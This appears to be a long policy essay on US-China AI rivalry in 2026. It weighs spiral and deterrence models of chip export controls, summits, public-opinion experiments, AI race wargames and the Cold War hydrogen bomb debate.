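On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule to close one of the largest gaps in the chip controls. Data centres outside the United States now need an American licence to supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, and exporters need one to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump was due to meet Xi in Shenzhen.

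The department's export-control bureau gave the rule a title that could alarm Beijing. In its press release, BIS (2026) describes the hardware as "super intelligence (SI) chips and servers". The bureau seems to use "super intelligence" as a new name for AI, since it applies the phrase to chips that companies already sell. It does not claim in the release that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the rest.

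China's foreign and commerce ministries did not mention a race to AGI in their replies to American chip restrictions. The foreign ministry complained of "typical economic coercion" and the suppression of China's high-tech industries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington insisted "on going its own way". Both ministries accused the United States of departing from what the two countries' leaders had agreed. They were defending a trade bargain and their companies' access to chips.

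China could have retaliated simply by letting its suspension of the 2024 ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports expire on 27 November, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs*. Stan also described an unwritten bargain behind the truce, in which Washington held off on new technology curbs and China kept exporting the minerals. The new rule arguably broke the American side of that bargain. Yet on 24 November, China extended the suspension for two more months.

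In extending the suspension, Beijing seems to have been following the timetable of the trade talks and keeping its strongest leverage for later. Earlier in November, it had already extended other pauses by two months. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told Voice of America that the new expiry date roughly matches that of the tariff deal. China also kept its ban on exports to American military users. At first sight the episode supports the deterrence model, since Washington tightened its controls and Beijing responded with a concession. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade institute, called the extension a sign of "continued goodwill and flexibility" in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

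The pressure was also milder than it might have been, because Chinese companies can still rent computing power in data centres inside the United States and the rule exempts systems that online retailers and social media companies use. Reuters notes that Trump often makes threats over technology before meeting Chinese leaders, so Beijing may have seen the rule as a bargaining position and taken it less seriously.

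It is too early to conclude that China will not retaliate against the new rule. After the controls of October 2022, China took more than seven months to act against Micron, and by early December 2026 the new rule was less than three weeks old. China can also retaliate without announcing it. American officials were already complaining that rare-earth magnets were arriving too slowly, though slow shipments can have causes other than retaliation.

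The rule may slow China's progress before it affects its policy. Stan reports that the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had expected nearly a third of China's advanced computing power to come from the source the rule targets. If China lost that third and could not replace it, work that would have taken its laboratories 12 months could take 18.

The suspension of the mineral ban now runs until 27 January 2027, 17 days after the trade truce is due to expire. The day after China announced the extension, Washington proposed a 20 per cent tariff on Chinese goods. If Beijing restores the ban, the cause will be hard to identify, though the move will look like delayed retaliation for the chip rule.

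## How China has reacted to American restraint and offers of talks

The spiral model predicts that China will reciprocate American restraint, while the deterrence model predicts that it will accept any concessions and ask for more. Since the summer of 2025, Washington has loosened some chip controls, American AI companies have talked about slowing down, and Trump and Xi have discussed AI at two summits. China's reactions match neither prediction well, perhaps partly because the United States showed little restraint.

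### Chips that Beijing kept out

The Trump administration first loosened its controls on the H20, Nvidia's chip for the Chinese market, in July 2025, when it dropped a ban it had imposed in April. It then arranged to take 15 per cent of the revenue from the chip's sales in China. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said on television that China would get only Nvidia's fourth-best chip, and that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack".

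On 31 July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained back doors, which Nvidia denied. Officials then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip, reportedly in part because they found Lutnick's remarks insulting. Beijing also reportedly asked Washington to relax its controls on high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese companies need to make their own AI chips.

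The request for memory fits the deterrence model, since China responded to one concession by seeking a larger one. Its refusal to buy the chips does not fit, because an expansionist state that thinks it has extracted a concession should at least take it. China seems to have wanted the means to make chips more than the chips themselves. Both a government that feared dependence and one with large ambitions would want that.

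Washington offered more in December 2025, when Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much stronger chip, to approved Chinese customers. The US government would take 25 per cent of the proceeds, and Nvidia's best chips would stay off limits. Trump said that Xi had "responded positively". Rules published in January 2026 also capped sales to China at half the volume that Nvidia sold to American customers.

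China kept most of these chips out too. In July 2026 it was considering letting Alibaba, ByteDance and others buy 200,000 of them, less than half what they had requested, according to *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (Zafar, 2026). Analysts cited in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) thought Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while still aiming for self-sufficiency. A week later, the American official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026).

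The first H200s entered the mainland in August under case-by-case Chinese import licences. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the United States allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. In practice they had to go to Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. By early November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to a Reuters report relayed by the Russian site ServerNews in *Таможня не даёт добро* (2026). At up to 700 watts each, they would draw up to about 420 megawatts, not counting cooling.

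Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a different explanation on 20 November, citing a "paucity of orders" from the Chinese as they tried to build their own chip industry (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which carries a Reuters report). He is probably right about that motive, but Chinese companies had asked for more than 400,000 chips by July, so the obstacle seems to have been their government rather than a lack of demand.

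China gave nothing obvious in return for the H200, which counts somewhat against the spiral model. Its refusal of the chips is harder to reconcile with the idea that Beijing is racing for a decisive advantage. A government that expected the next few years to decide who rules the world would have wanted those 600,000 chips running at once instead of losing value in storage.

The refusal also weakens the usual objection that selling chips gives China a cumulative resource, but only while it lasts, since Beijing could let the stock in Hong Kong across the border at any time. Until the curbs of November 2026, Chinese companies could also rent advanced chips in other countries, so China lost less computing power by keeping the H200 out than it would appear from the numbers.

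### A slowdown that looked like a trick

In September 2026, Amodei's essay on pacing AI started a debate in the United States about whether to slow down. Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, supported him. According to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Altman also scaled back OpenAI's development and wrote that "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness."

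This was the closest the United States came to restraint on AI itself, but the government had not offered it. A day after Amodei's essay, Trump blamed warnings about AI on "negative forces" and said he was more concerned about losing the American lead over China (*Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead* (2026)). House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would make the country lose its edge over China.

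Chinese experts told the state-run Global Times that both American camps in the argument wanted to contain China. The Russian state outlet Sputnik republished the article during Xi's visit to Washington, as *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026). Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert, called the slowdown talk a way to pressure China and predicted that no company would slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running."

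Ma had some grounds for suspicion, since Amodei paired the slowdown with tighter chip controls on China and limited it to the size of the American lead. A Chinese reader who understood the plan correctly could conclude that it would keep China behind.

A reading like Ma's removes the benefit that the spiral model expects from restraint. Suppose Chinese officials think there is a 40 per cent chance that the United States is a security seeker. They expect a security seeker to talk about slowing down 50 per cent of the time, and a country bent on dominance to do so 10 per cent of the time. Hearing such talk should raise their estimate to 77 per cent. If they instead expect a country bent on dominance to talk this way just as often, as a trick, their estimate should stay at 40 per cent.

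Seeing American restraint as a trick also prevents the harm that the deterrence model predicts. Beijing would not take a trick as a sign of weakness, so it would have no reason to expect new demands to succeed. China might still gain ground if American companies did slow down, but by continuing as before rather than by demanding more.

One of the experts, the trade researcher Li Yong, came closer to seeing weakness, calling the slowdown a "face-saving excuse" for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming edge. Someone who agreed might well conclude that China should press on because the American strategy was failing.

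These opinions may not be the government's. Ma and Li work on telecoms and trade, and Global Times tends to choose experts who take a hard line on the United States. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, was vaguer when reporters asked about the slowdown, criticising "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" but not calling the proposal a plot. None of them suggested that China should slow down too.

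### What the two governments recorded

Xi's state visit to Washington ended on 25 September with the first AI agreements of Trump's second term. The two governments had prepared them in trade talks. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as "candid, in-depth and constructive". Bessent had pressed for a channel for the two countries to tell each other about AI incidents, and China accepted it.

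The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced the channel and a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". It also reported that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for all AI. The Chinese State Council's version, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is almost identical but uses "AI" wherever the American text uses "SI".

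Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) does not mention the new name either. CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry said it "respects" Trump's choice of term and attaches importance to it. This is more polite than a refusal, but far from agreement.

On 29 September, Trump ordered federal agencies to adopt the term "Super Intelligence" and gave regulators 60 days to define it. There is little sign that the term alarmed people in China, though it could have. The Chinese scholar Jiang Yuhao evidently took it for branding. According to *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), Jiang replied that a new label would not fix AI's failure to raise productivity outside the technology industry.

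The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said the next day that they "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails", as jacquesthibs quotes him. Bessent told CNBC that they had also agreed on military AI. He first said that humans would be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but later said only that no "major military operation" should start without a human. The second version doesn't cover smaller operations or anything an AI system does after an operation begins.

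According to China's account of the meeting, in Xiong (2026), *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, Xi asked for more communication and coordination to guard against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control. The account doesn't mention guardrails or military AI.

| Subject | American record | Chinese record |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | Both leaders agreed on "super intelligence" | "AI"; the foreign ministry "respects" Trump's term |
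| Regular talks | A dialogue on risks and benefits, next round by November 2026 | The same, next round in November 2026 |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel | The same |
| Guardrails | Trump says the two sides will set joint ones | No mention; Xi wants more coordination on security risks |
| Military AI | Bessent says humans must take part in major decisions | No mention; Xi wants AI to stay under human control |

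The records agree on procedures (the talks and the channel) but differ on limits. Even the procedures lack detail. Neither Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, nor Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, could find out what would count as an incident. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the military understanding would work.

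Neither record contains a binding commitment. The closest thing to a formal document is a memorandum on military crisis communication, which is not specifically about AI. The two armed forces promised in September to sign it "as soon as possible". In November 2024, President Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published that commitment. The Shenzhen understanding would cover much more, but so far only the Americans have announced it.

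The Trump administration does not want binding global rules and has refused China's calls for more international rules. After the September summit, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". In Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi called for human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026).

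China pressed Washington on Taiwan. According to the Chinese account, Xi told Trump that the United States should "keep doing the right thing" on the island, and Trump said that the United States did not support Taiwanese independence. That has been the usual American position for decades, so his statement is poor evidence that talks about AI encouraged Beijing to demand concessions elsewhere.

### Was the United States holding back?

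The chip sales were hardly a sacrifice, since Nvidia wanted the revenue, the US government took a share of it, and the commerce secretary said publicly that the aim was to make China dependent on American technology. A Chinese official could have seen the sales as an attempt to keep Huawei from replacing Nvidia, which would be a good reason to refuse the chips.

The talks did not slow any American project, and the United States took a firmer line around the same time. The Commerce Department issued its new chip curbs three days before the Shenzhen meeting. After the meeting, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

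China's behaviour therefore does not show how it would respond to an American decision to hold back on AGI. Neither people who warn of a spiral nor people who fear exploitation can cite it as evidence of whether restraint works.

The H200 sales suggest that Washington does not fully believe that AGI is decisive, so supporters of the decision could object that the sales were a real concession. But the sales are much weaker evidence of Washington's intentions, because a government that wanted to dominate China by other means could sell the same chips for profit.

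### What a costly signal would require

In Kydd's theory, a reassuring signal has to be too costly for an expansionist state to fake, so Beijing would learn little from such gestures. Let g be what a state gains from being trusted, and let the signal cost a security seeker c and an expansionist state C. The signal works if

c < g < C.

Either kind of state gives up almost nothing by holding talks and earns money by selling chips, so C is below g in both cases and an expansionist state would make the same gestures. In December 1988, by contrast, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced that his country would cut its forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. A leader would have needed those tanks to invade Western Europe but not to defend the Soviet Union.

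An equivalent signal for AI would require the United States to give up something that is useful mainly for dominance. Washington could limit how much computing power American companies use to automate AI research, and let Chinese inspectors check. A government seeking a decisive advantage would lose more from this limit than one that wanted better medicine and a stronger economy, because automated research is the most likely way to get such an advantage. Inspection would be difficult, for the reasons Vaynman and Volpe give. Postponing a very large data centre would be a simpler signal. China could confirm the delay by satellite, although a company could move the chips elsewhere.

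Neither government has tried anything like this. Trump opposes slowing down, and private companies run the American projects, so even a sincere company cannot promise much on the country's behalf. Altman's slowdown may have hurt OpenAI, but outsiders have no good way to measure how much, and Altman cannot stop Washington from encouraging his competitors.

A deeper obstacle is that believing AGI is decisive can stop a peaceful state from showing that it is peaceful. Suppose a state gains 2 from being trusted, and that a security seeker would lose 1 by limiting automated research while an expansionist state would lose 5. Only the security seeker would accept the limit, so accepting it would be a good signal. But if the security seeker becomes convinced that falling behind means permanent subjection, it must also consider the risk that its rival will ignore the limit and win. A 10 per cent risk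 of losing 20 raises its expected loss from 1 to 3, which is more than it gains from being trusted. It would then reject the limit, even though it is just as peaceful as before.

A smaller limit might still work, but only if the security seeker would lose less than 2 from it, including the risk, and an expansionist state would lose more than 2. Such a limit is harder to find the more decisive people think AGI is.

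### Did firmness bring Beijing to the table?

Supporters of firmness can explain the summits differently. They can argue that four years of chip controls convinced Beijing that it could not simply outbuild the United States, so it accepted talks, an incident channel and perhaps limits on military AI. The timing is consistent with this argument, since China accepted the channel after years of pressure. The new curbs also did not stop Xi from meeting Trump.

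But China had already been willing to talk. In October 2023 it proposed a Global AI Governance Initiative, and in May 2024 American and Chinese officials met in Geneva to discuss the risks of AI. Both came after the first chip controls, so pressure may have influenced China, but the latest measures were not needed to start a conversation. Since China had already been asking for international rules, its agreement to discuss them is not much of a concession.

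China has also responded to American firmness by reducing contact. It suspended several military contacts in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and nuclear arms control talks in July 2024 over American arms sales to the island. Chip controls have not provoked the same reaction, perhaps because Beijing considers them less of an insult to its sovereignty than the visit or the arms sales.

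A shared fear of AI could explain the agreements without either model. Analysts told ABC News that AI out of human control would threaten both countries, though they disagreed about how likely AI was to escape control. The summit came soon after the swarm attack involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, and Xi spoke of human control at both meetings. But Sarah Kreps told ABC that it is "very difficult to take aggressive action together" because both governments value AI for global competition.

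These explanations lead to different expectations. If China agreed to talks because of pressure, it should eventually accept something it had refused, such as inspections or a limit on its own laboratories, and it should lose interest in talks when Washington eases the controls. If American restraint reassures China, the talks should deepen after a real concession and stall after new curbs. If the two governments are mainly afraid of accidents, they should keep using the incident channel even as trade relations worsen.

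Washington has so often tightened controls and offered talks in the same week that evidence from inside China would help more than the timing of its reactions. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that analysts valued the September summit chiefly for setting up working groups that could keep disputes from escalating. Chinese officials' requests in those groups, and their offers in return, would be better evidence than either leader's public statements. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

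## Whether each side sees how its own moves look to the other

A government can keep a spiral going for years without noticing the fear it causes. Americans had good reason to ask whether China was acting out of fear in July 2017, when its State Council published a national AI plan, and again in January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model.

### How Americans read the 2017 plan and DeepSeek

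Transformer traces American fears of losing an AI race to China's 2017 plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. In a sponsored article in *The Atlantic*, the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS described a technological contest at least as consequential as the space race. In 2025, OpenAI was still warning the US government of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030" (quoted in Abiri).

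These readings were fair, since a country can't lead the world without overtaking whoever leads now, but they left out what China may have been reacting to. In 2016, AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat one of the world's best players of Go, a game that began in China, and the Obama White House published a national plan for AI research. China's plan said that the major developed countries were already treating AI as a route to competitiveness and national security. Either a frightened government or an ambitious one that wanted an excuse could have written that.

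In 2021, the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by Eric Schmidt, warned that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". It recommended that the Pentagon spend five times as much on AI and that the US government tighten controls on chipmaking equipment. A Chinese official could have given much the same warning about American plans and resources, and cited those recommendations as evidence.

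DeepSeek released R1 on the day Trump took office and revoked President Biden's executive order on AI. David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, concluded that the race was very competitive. He said that Biden's order had held American companies back, and that Biden had issued it without asking whether China would do the same. Sacks treated R1 as evidence of what Chinese companies could do and drew a lesson about American regulation, but he did not address China's motives. One defensive interpretation was that a company short of the best chips had learned to get more out of the ones it had.

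Officials may have considered Chinese fears in private. Axios reporters wrote in January 2025 that every background conversation with Biden's senior team "came back to China", according to Transformer. This suggests that officials paid close attention to China, though not necessarily to what worried its leaders. Officials also disagreed about AGI. Some of Biden's advisers thought it was close and would bring lasting dominance, while Sriram Krishnan, an adviser to Trump, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong".

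Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment warns that American policymakers may have an increasingly unrealistic picture of China's AI priorities. One likely cause is mirror-imaging, or assuming that the other side thinks as you do. The foreword to Abbe (2026), a monograph on American and Chinese judgement, advises US policymakers to avoid this error. Americans can make it alongside the seemingly opposite mistake in the spiral model, which is failing to credit a rival with fears like their own. They can assume that Beijing shares their belief in a decisive advantage without assuming that it also shares their fear of losing.

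### Who gains from the race story

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who wrote *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, and his co-authors offer a less innocent explanation in *When the chips are down* (2026). They argue that technology companies promoted the story of a race with China to win contracts and avoid regulation. One of the co-authors set out much of the evidence in *Transformer*.

Some of the evidence concerns government money. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, and the software company Palantir, whose chief executive made similar warnings, won contracts worth up to $10 billion. Other evidence concerns regulation. In 2024, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website telling Californians that a bill requiring safety tests would "let China take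 the lead on AI". In its submission on the AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every proposal, including one to relax copyright rules on training data.

In 2017, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to match it. One official later concluded that this was "just being used as a sales pitch". The episode is good evidence that a company exaggerated the threat, but weaker evidence that such exaggeration shaped policy, because at least one official recognized it.

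Most of the other evidence shows that companies had a motive. Wang may have believed what he said, and the Pentagon may have wanted Scale's software anyway. The companies also used the race to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic cites China when it calls for tighter chip controls, while Nvidia says America wins by selling its technology to the world. Their lobbying could help explain why officials talk so much about China, but it cannot easily explain which policy they choose.

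Not everyone who promoted the idea stood to profit. Transformer lists the think tanks CSET and RAND among the influences on Biden's policy, and discloses that its own main funder, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, had funded both. People who feared that AGI might be catastrophic had reasons other than profit to worry about who built it first. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) puts more weight on the state, arguing that officials and policy commentators drive the narrative because they see AI's military and civilian uses as key to national security. Abiri blames both companies and officials.

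An official who honestly overestimates China's drive for AGI and a lobbyist who deliberately exaggerates it for money can give identical speeches, but the two problems need different remedies. The official might change their mind after better intelligence, direct talks or a concession that China would be unlikely to make if it were racing for AGI. These won't change what the lobbyist says, so the remedies in that case are domestic, such as making people disclose who pays for their claims about China and getting estimates from analysts with no stake in the contracts.

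People with a stake in AI development may even use Chinese reassurance to support their case. At a 2026 event with two Chinese scientists, Senator Bernie Sanders called for international cooperation on AI regulation. Doug Kelly, who runs the Meta-funded advocacy group American Edge Project, responded that Chinese propaganda was meant to persuade Americans to stop building data centres, and that lawmakers like Sanders were "walking right into it".

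Deliberate exaggeration should change with the speaker's interests. Mark Zuckerberg jogged around Tiananmen Square in 2016, when Facebook was courting the Chinese government. Two years later, when the Senate was questioning him about a privacy scandal, he warned that regulation could make America fall behind Chinese competitors. Honest misperception should be more stable, and should also appear among people who have nothing to gain from the claim.

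Both explanations can be true, since a company may exaggerate to an official who sincerely believes it. Beijing has to deal with the resulting policy either way, but Chinese leaders have less reason to panic if they think the claims are a sales pitch.

### Does imagining the other side's view help?

Ordinary people have no contracts to win, so surveys of the public are a cleaner test of honest misperception. Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek ran parallel survey experiments in China and the United States, published in *World Politics* in 2024. They tested whether people see their own country's actions as defensive without realising how those actions look to the other side, as the security dilemma requires. They found evidence of this in both countries, and an abstract on Kertzer's website describes it as especially pronounced among Chinese respondents.

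They also tested perspective-taking, in which people imagine how things look to the other side. Scholars had long recommended it to calm conflicts. It changed which policies respondents preferred, but often towards escalation. According to the published abstract on HKU's *Faculty members* page, perspective-taking can backfire when people see a threat to their identity or goals.

An American who imagines being a Chinese official might conclude that the official fears American power, and so favour restraint, or that the official wants to replace the United States as the leading power, and so favour a build-up. Perspective-taking can therefore calm only people who conclude that the other side is afraid. A claim that AGI is decisive probably makes the second conclusion more common, because it presents a rival's success as a threat to everything a country values. Abbe also identifies risks in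 relying on perspective-taking and empathy to correct misperceptions.

Other remedies have not done much better. Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, ran parallel experiments in the two countries in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. They prompted respondents to think about four things that theorists expect to ease the security dilemma:

- whether a country can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones;
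- the economic ties between the two countries;
- nuclear weapons;
- the fact that each side's fear feeds the other's.

None of these easily reduced the sense of threat. This is discouraging for two proposals about AI. Vaynman and Volpe want governments to make military AI look different from civilian AI, but ordinary people may not find the difference reassuring. Fearon may be right that nuclear weapons would protect a country that came second in AI, but reminding people of those weapons may not make them feel safe.

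There is some evidence on the other side. *Perspective Taking through Partisan Eyes*, a three-wave survey experiment with 6,292 respondents, found that asking people to take another state's perspective modestly increased support for international cooperation. The whole effect came from people with weak party loyalties, and it appeared whether the partner was China or India. The experiment covered climate change and nuclear non-proliferation, where countries share a danger, which suggests that perspective-taking might help more in talks on AI accidents than in an argument over who should lead. *Patriotism or Pressure?* (2025), a reanalysis of Chinese and American data about the South China Sea, also found that perspective-taking reduced support for escalation. But changes in how people saw the security dilemma explained only a limited part of that effect, and nationalism consistently increased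 support for escalation.

These experiments were about familiar disputes, and experiments about AI could produce different results. People have held opinions about Chinese warships for years, but many know little about AGI, so they might be easier to reassure or frighten about AI.

### Why firmness comes naturally

Some psychological research suggests that people tend towards the deterrence model before they have thought much about a particular rival. Brian Rathbun, Caleb Pomeroy and Kertzer combined an experiment under time pressure, a survey of thinking styles, a text analysis of American officials in the Cold War and a case study of Ronald Reagan. They found that people favour retaliation and standing firm when they rely on intuition, but tend towards diplomacy when they analyse the situation carefully. They think evolution may have favoured the intuition because it solved real problems,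 so it is not necessarily a mistake. But if AI speeds up a crisis, leaders will have less time to check whether the intuition fits the case.

An American lead might not calm Americans either. *The Damocles Delusion* draws on experiments in the United States and China, a survey of Russian elites and Cold War documents from American officials. Its evidence suggests that feeling powerful makes people see more threats, because they rely more on gut feeling. Amodei and Aschenbrenner want a lead partly so that the United States can slow down. If a lead also makes American officials more fearful, they may use less of it for safety than those plans require. The same research raises the possibility that leaders of rising states feel more fear than leaders of declining ones, which would make China's leaders more anxious as their country catches up.

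Senders also overestimate how well their signals work. In Quek's three controlled experiments, published in 2016, participants with high resolve were more likely to pay a cost to show it, as theory predicts, but receivers did not back down as the senders expected. Washington could make the same mistake with chip controls by assuming that Beijing must see them as proof of determination because they are costly to American companies. Quek's experiments were about resolve, but costly gestures of restraint may be just as easy to misread.

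### What happened in the simulations

Researchers have also looked for spirals by asking people to play the governments and companies in an AI race. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes lessons from 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, the game that Katzke and Futerman cite. The sessions ran from September 2020 to July 2024 and lasted almost 200 hours in total. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), the game typically has four teams, representing AI companies and governments such as those of China and the United States. The teams compete for researchers, computing power and data while trying to build radically transformative AI.

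In the games, the players usually split into national blocs, with American companies siding with Washington and Chinese companies with Beijing. The losing bloc often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its system. Theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets was one of the most common events. Governments sometimes used force over Taiwan before the final stage, but Taiwan did not determine the outcome. Disrupting the supply of chips slowed AI without stopping it, and made the situation less stable.

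These results look like a spiral, but the game also gives some reason to doubt that AGI would be decisive. Teams often reached radically transformative AI at the same time, leaving several powers instead of one. Theft may have helped the slower teams keep up. Players could therefore fight to prevent a decisive advantage that, in many games, nobody would have gained.

Players rarely agreed to slow down without strong government intervention, and deception was common even after they signed an agreement. The facilitators came to believe that an agreement protecting the autonomy of both democratic and non-democratic governments was critical to a good outcome. A government that expects to survive coming second has less reason to attack the leader, which is close to Schelling's point about assurance.

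The findings come from an elicitation expert's structured questioning of the game's three lead facilitators, so "often" and "typically" reflect the facilitators' memories. The game is partly meant to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, and its rules put the players in something like a race from the start. It can therefore show how people behave once they believe they are racing, but not whether China and the United States would have started racing.

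*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on RAND exercises that used a scenario called Two Moonshots, in which Americans advised on an acute crisis for the United States in a discussion led by a simulated national security adviser. Participants who saw a first-mover advantage in AGI wanted a more aggressive response. Both models would predict this of people who think coming second is intolerable. The belief in a first-mover advantage may have caused the aggression, or people who already favoured firmness may have been readier to accept the belief. A future exercise could separate these explanations by telling a random half of the groups that the first country to build AGI would gain a decisive advantage.

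### Can publics and players stand in for leaders?

Political scientists often object that ordinary people are poor substitutes for leaders. Kertzer compared 162 pairs of experimental results from political elites and the public, and found that scholars exaggerate how differently the two groups decide. Survey results therefore deserve some weight. But researchers cannot ask China's Politburo these questions, and even an ordinary legislator differs from a leader who has secret intelligence and may have to start a war.

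Taking advice from a group may not correct a leader's individual mistakes. In three large experiments, Kertzer and other colleagues found that groups were just as prone as individuals to biases such as reactive devaluation, the tendency to think less of an offer because a rival made it. The Chinese experts who called the American slowdown a trick may have had good reasons, but people with this bias would have reached the same conclusion about a sincere offer. In another experiment, groups started with higher estimates of an adversary's resolve than individuals did and changed them less when new information arrived.

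Advisers' attitudes matter in real governments too. Tyler Jost, Kertzer and two colleagues studied 2,685 foreign policy discussions between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. Presidents were more likely to choose conflict when hawks dominated the discussion, even after the researchers accounted for the presidents' own views. A survey of average Americans therefore cannot predict what a meeting will decide when most participants are hawks.

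Another problem with games is that someone has to play the other side. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising noticed that even American players struggled to switch quickly between playing a president of one party and a president of the other. Playing the head of the Chinese Communist Party is presumably harder. They also found that China was more consistent and rational than the United States in reducing risks in the games, but this reflects how participants thought China would behave. RAND's participants had less of this difficulty because they were advising on an American response.

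Public opinion can also constrain leaders who worry about it. In 2015, Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston asked Chinese respondents how they would judge a leader who made concessions in a territorial crisis. Compared with the baseline for making concessions, approval rose if the leader, for example, cited the costs to China's development or accepted United Nations mediation. It fell only if the leader backed down in the face of American military threats, and it fell most among nationalists and hawks. If Chinese leaders feel bound by public opinion, a public American threat could make it harder for them to accept terms they might otherwise have taken.

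Quek and John Koo found that during the trade war, Beijing could reduce public disapproval of backing down by presenting the result as a win. But this could stop working when the United States described its own side of the settlement as a win in the same terms, even if the United States had backed down.

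## Two Cold War tests: the hydrogen bomb and missile defence

Unlike surveys and games, Cold War archives can show, up to a point, what a rival government did when Americans talked of a weapon that would change everything. The United States debated two such weapons before they existed: the hydrogen bomb in 1949 and a shield against nuclear missiles in 1983. Soviet documents and memoirs now show much of Moscow's reaction. In both cases, the claim, the programme and the result came months or years apart, so their effects are easier to separate than those of chip controls and American claims about AI, which have usually arrived together.

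### The advice of October 1949

A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to set off nuclear fusion, and its power has no natural limit. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, years before most American officials expected it. A few scientists and politicians wanted to answer with a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb, then known as the Super. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, the physicist Herbert York (1975) summarises their argument that forgoing the weapon would at best make the United States a second-class power and at worst amount to surrender. Their argument resembles a decisive-advantage claim, but they made it in secret.

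The Atomic Energy Commission's General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, considered the proposal to develop a hydrogen bomb over a weekend in October. The eight members present thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but all eight opposed it. Six wanted the United States to renounce the bomb unconditionally. To the argument that the Russians might build one, these six replied that "our undertaking it will not prove a deterrent to them" and that the United States could answer any attack with its stock of atomic bombs.

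The other two, Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, wanted to invite all nations to pledge not to build the hydrogen bomb. The pledge could work without inspectors because nobody could be sure a design worked without testing it, and other countries could probably detect a test from a distance.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff disagreed. They told President Truman that a Soviet hydrogen bomb without an American one "would be intolerable", and that American restraint would not stop anyone else from building one. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, wrote in The New York Review of Books in 1982 that Truman made the decision in a seven-minute meeting. Truman asked whether the Russians could build one, his advisers nodded, and he said there was no choice.

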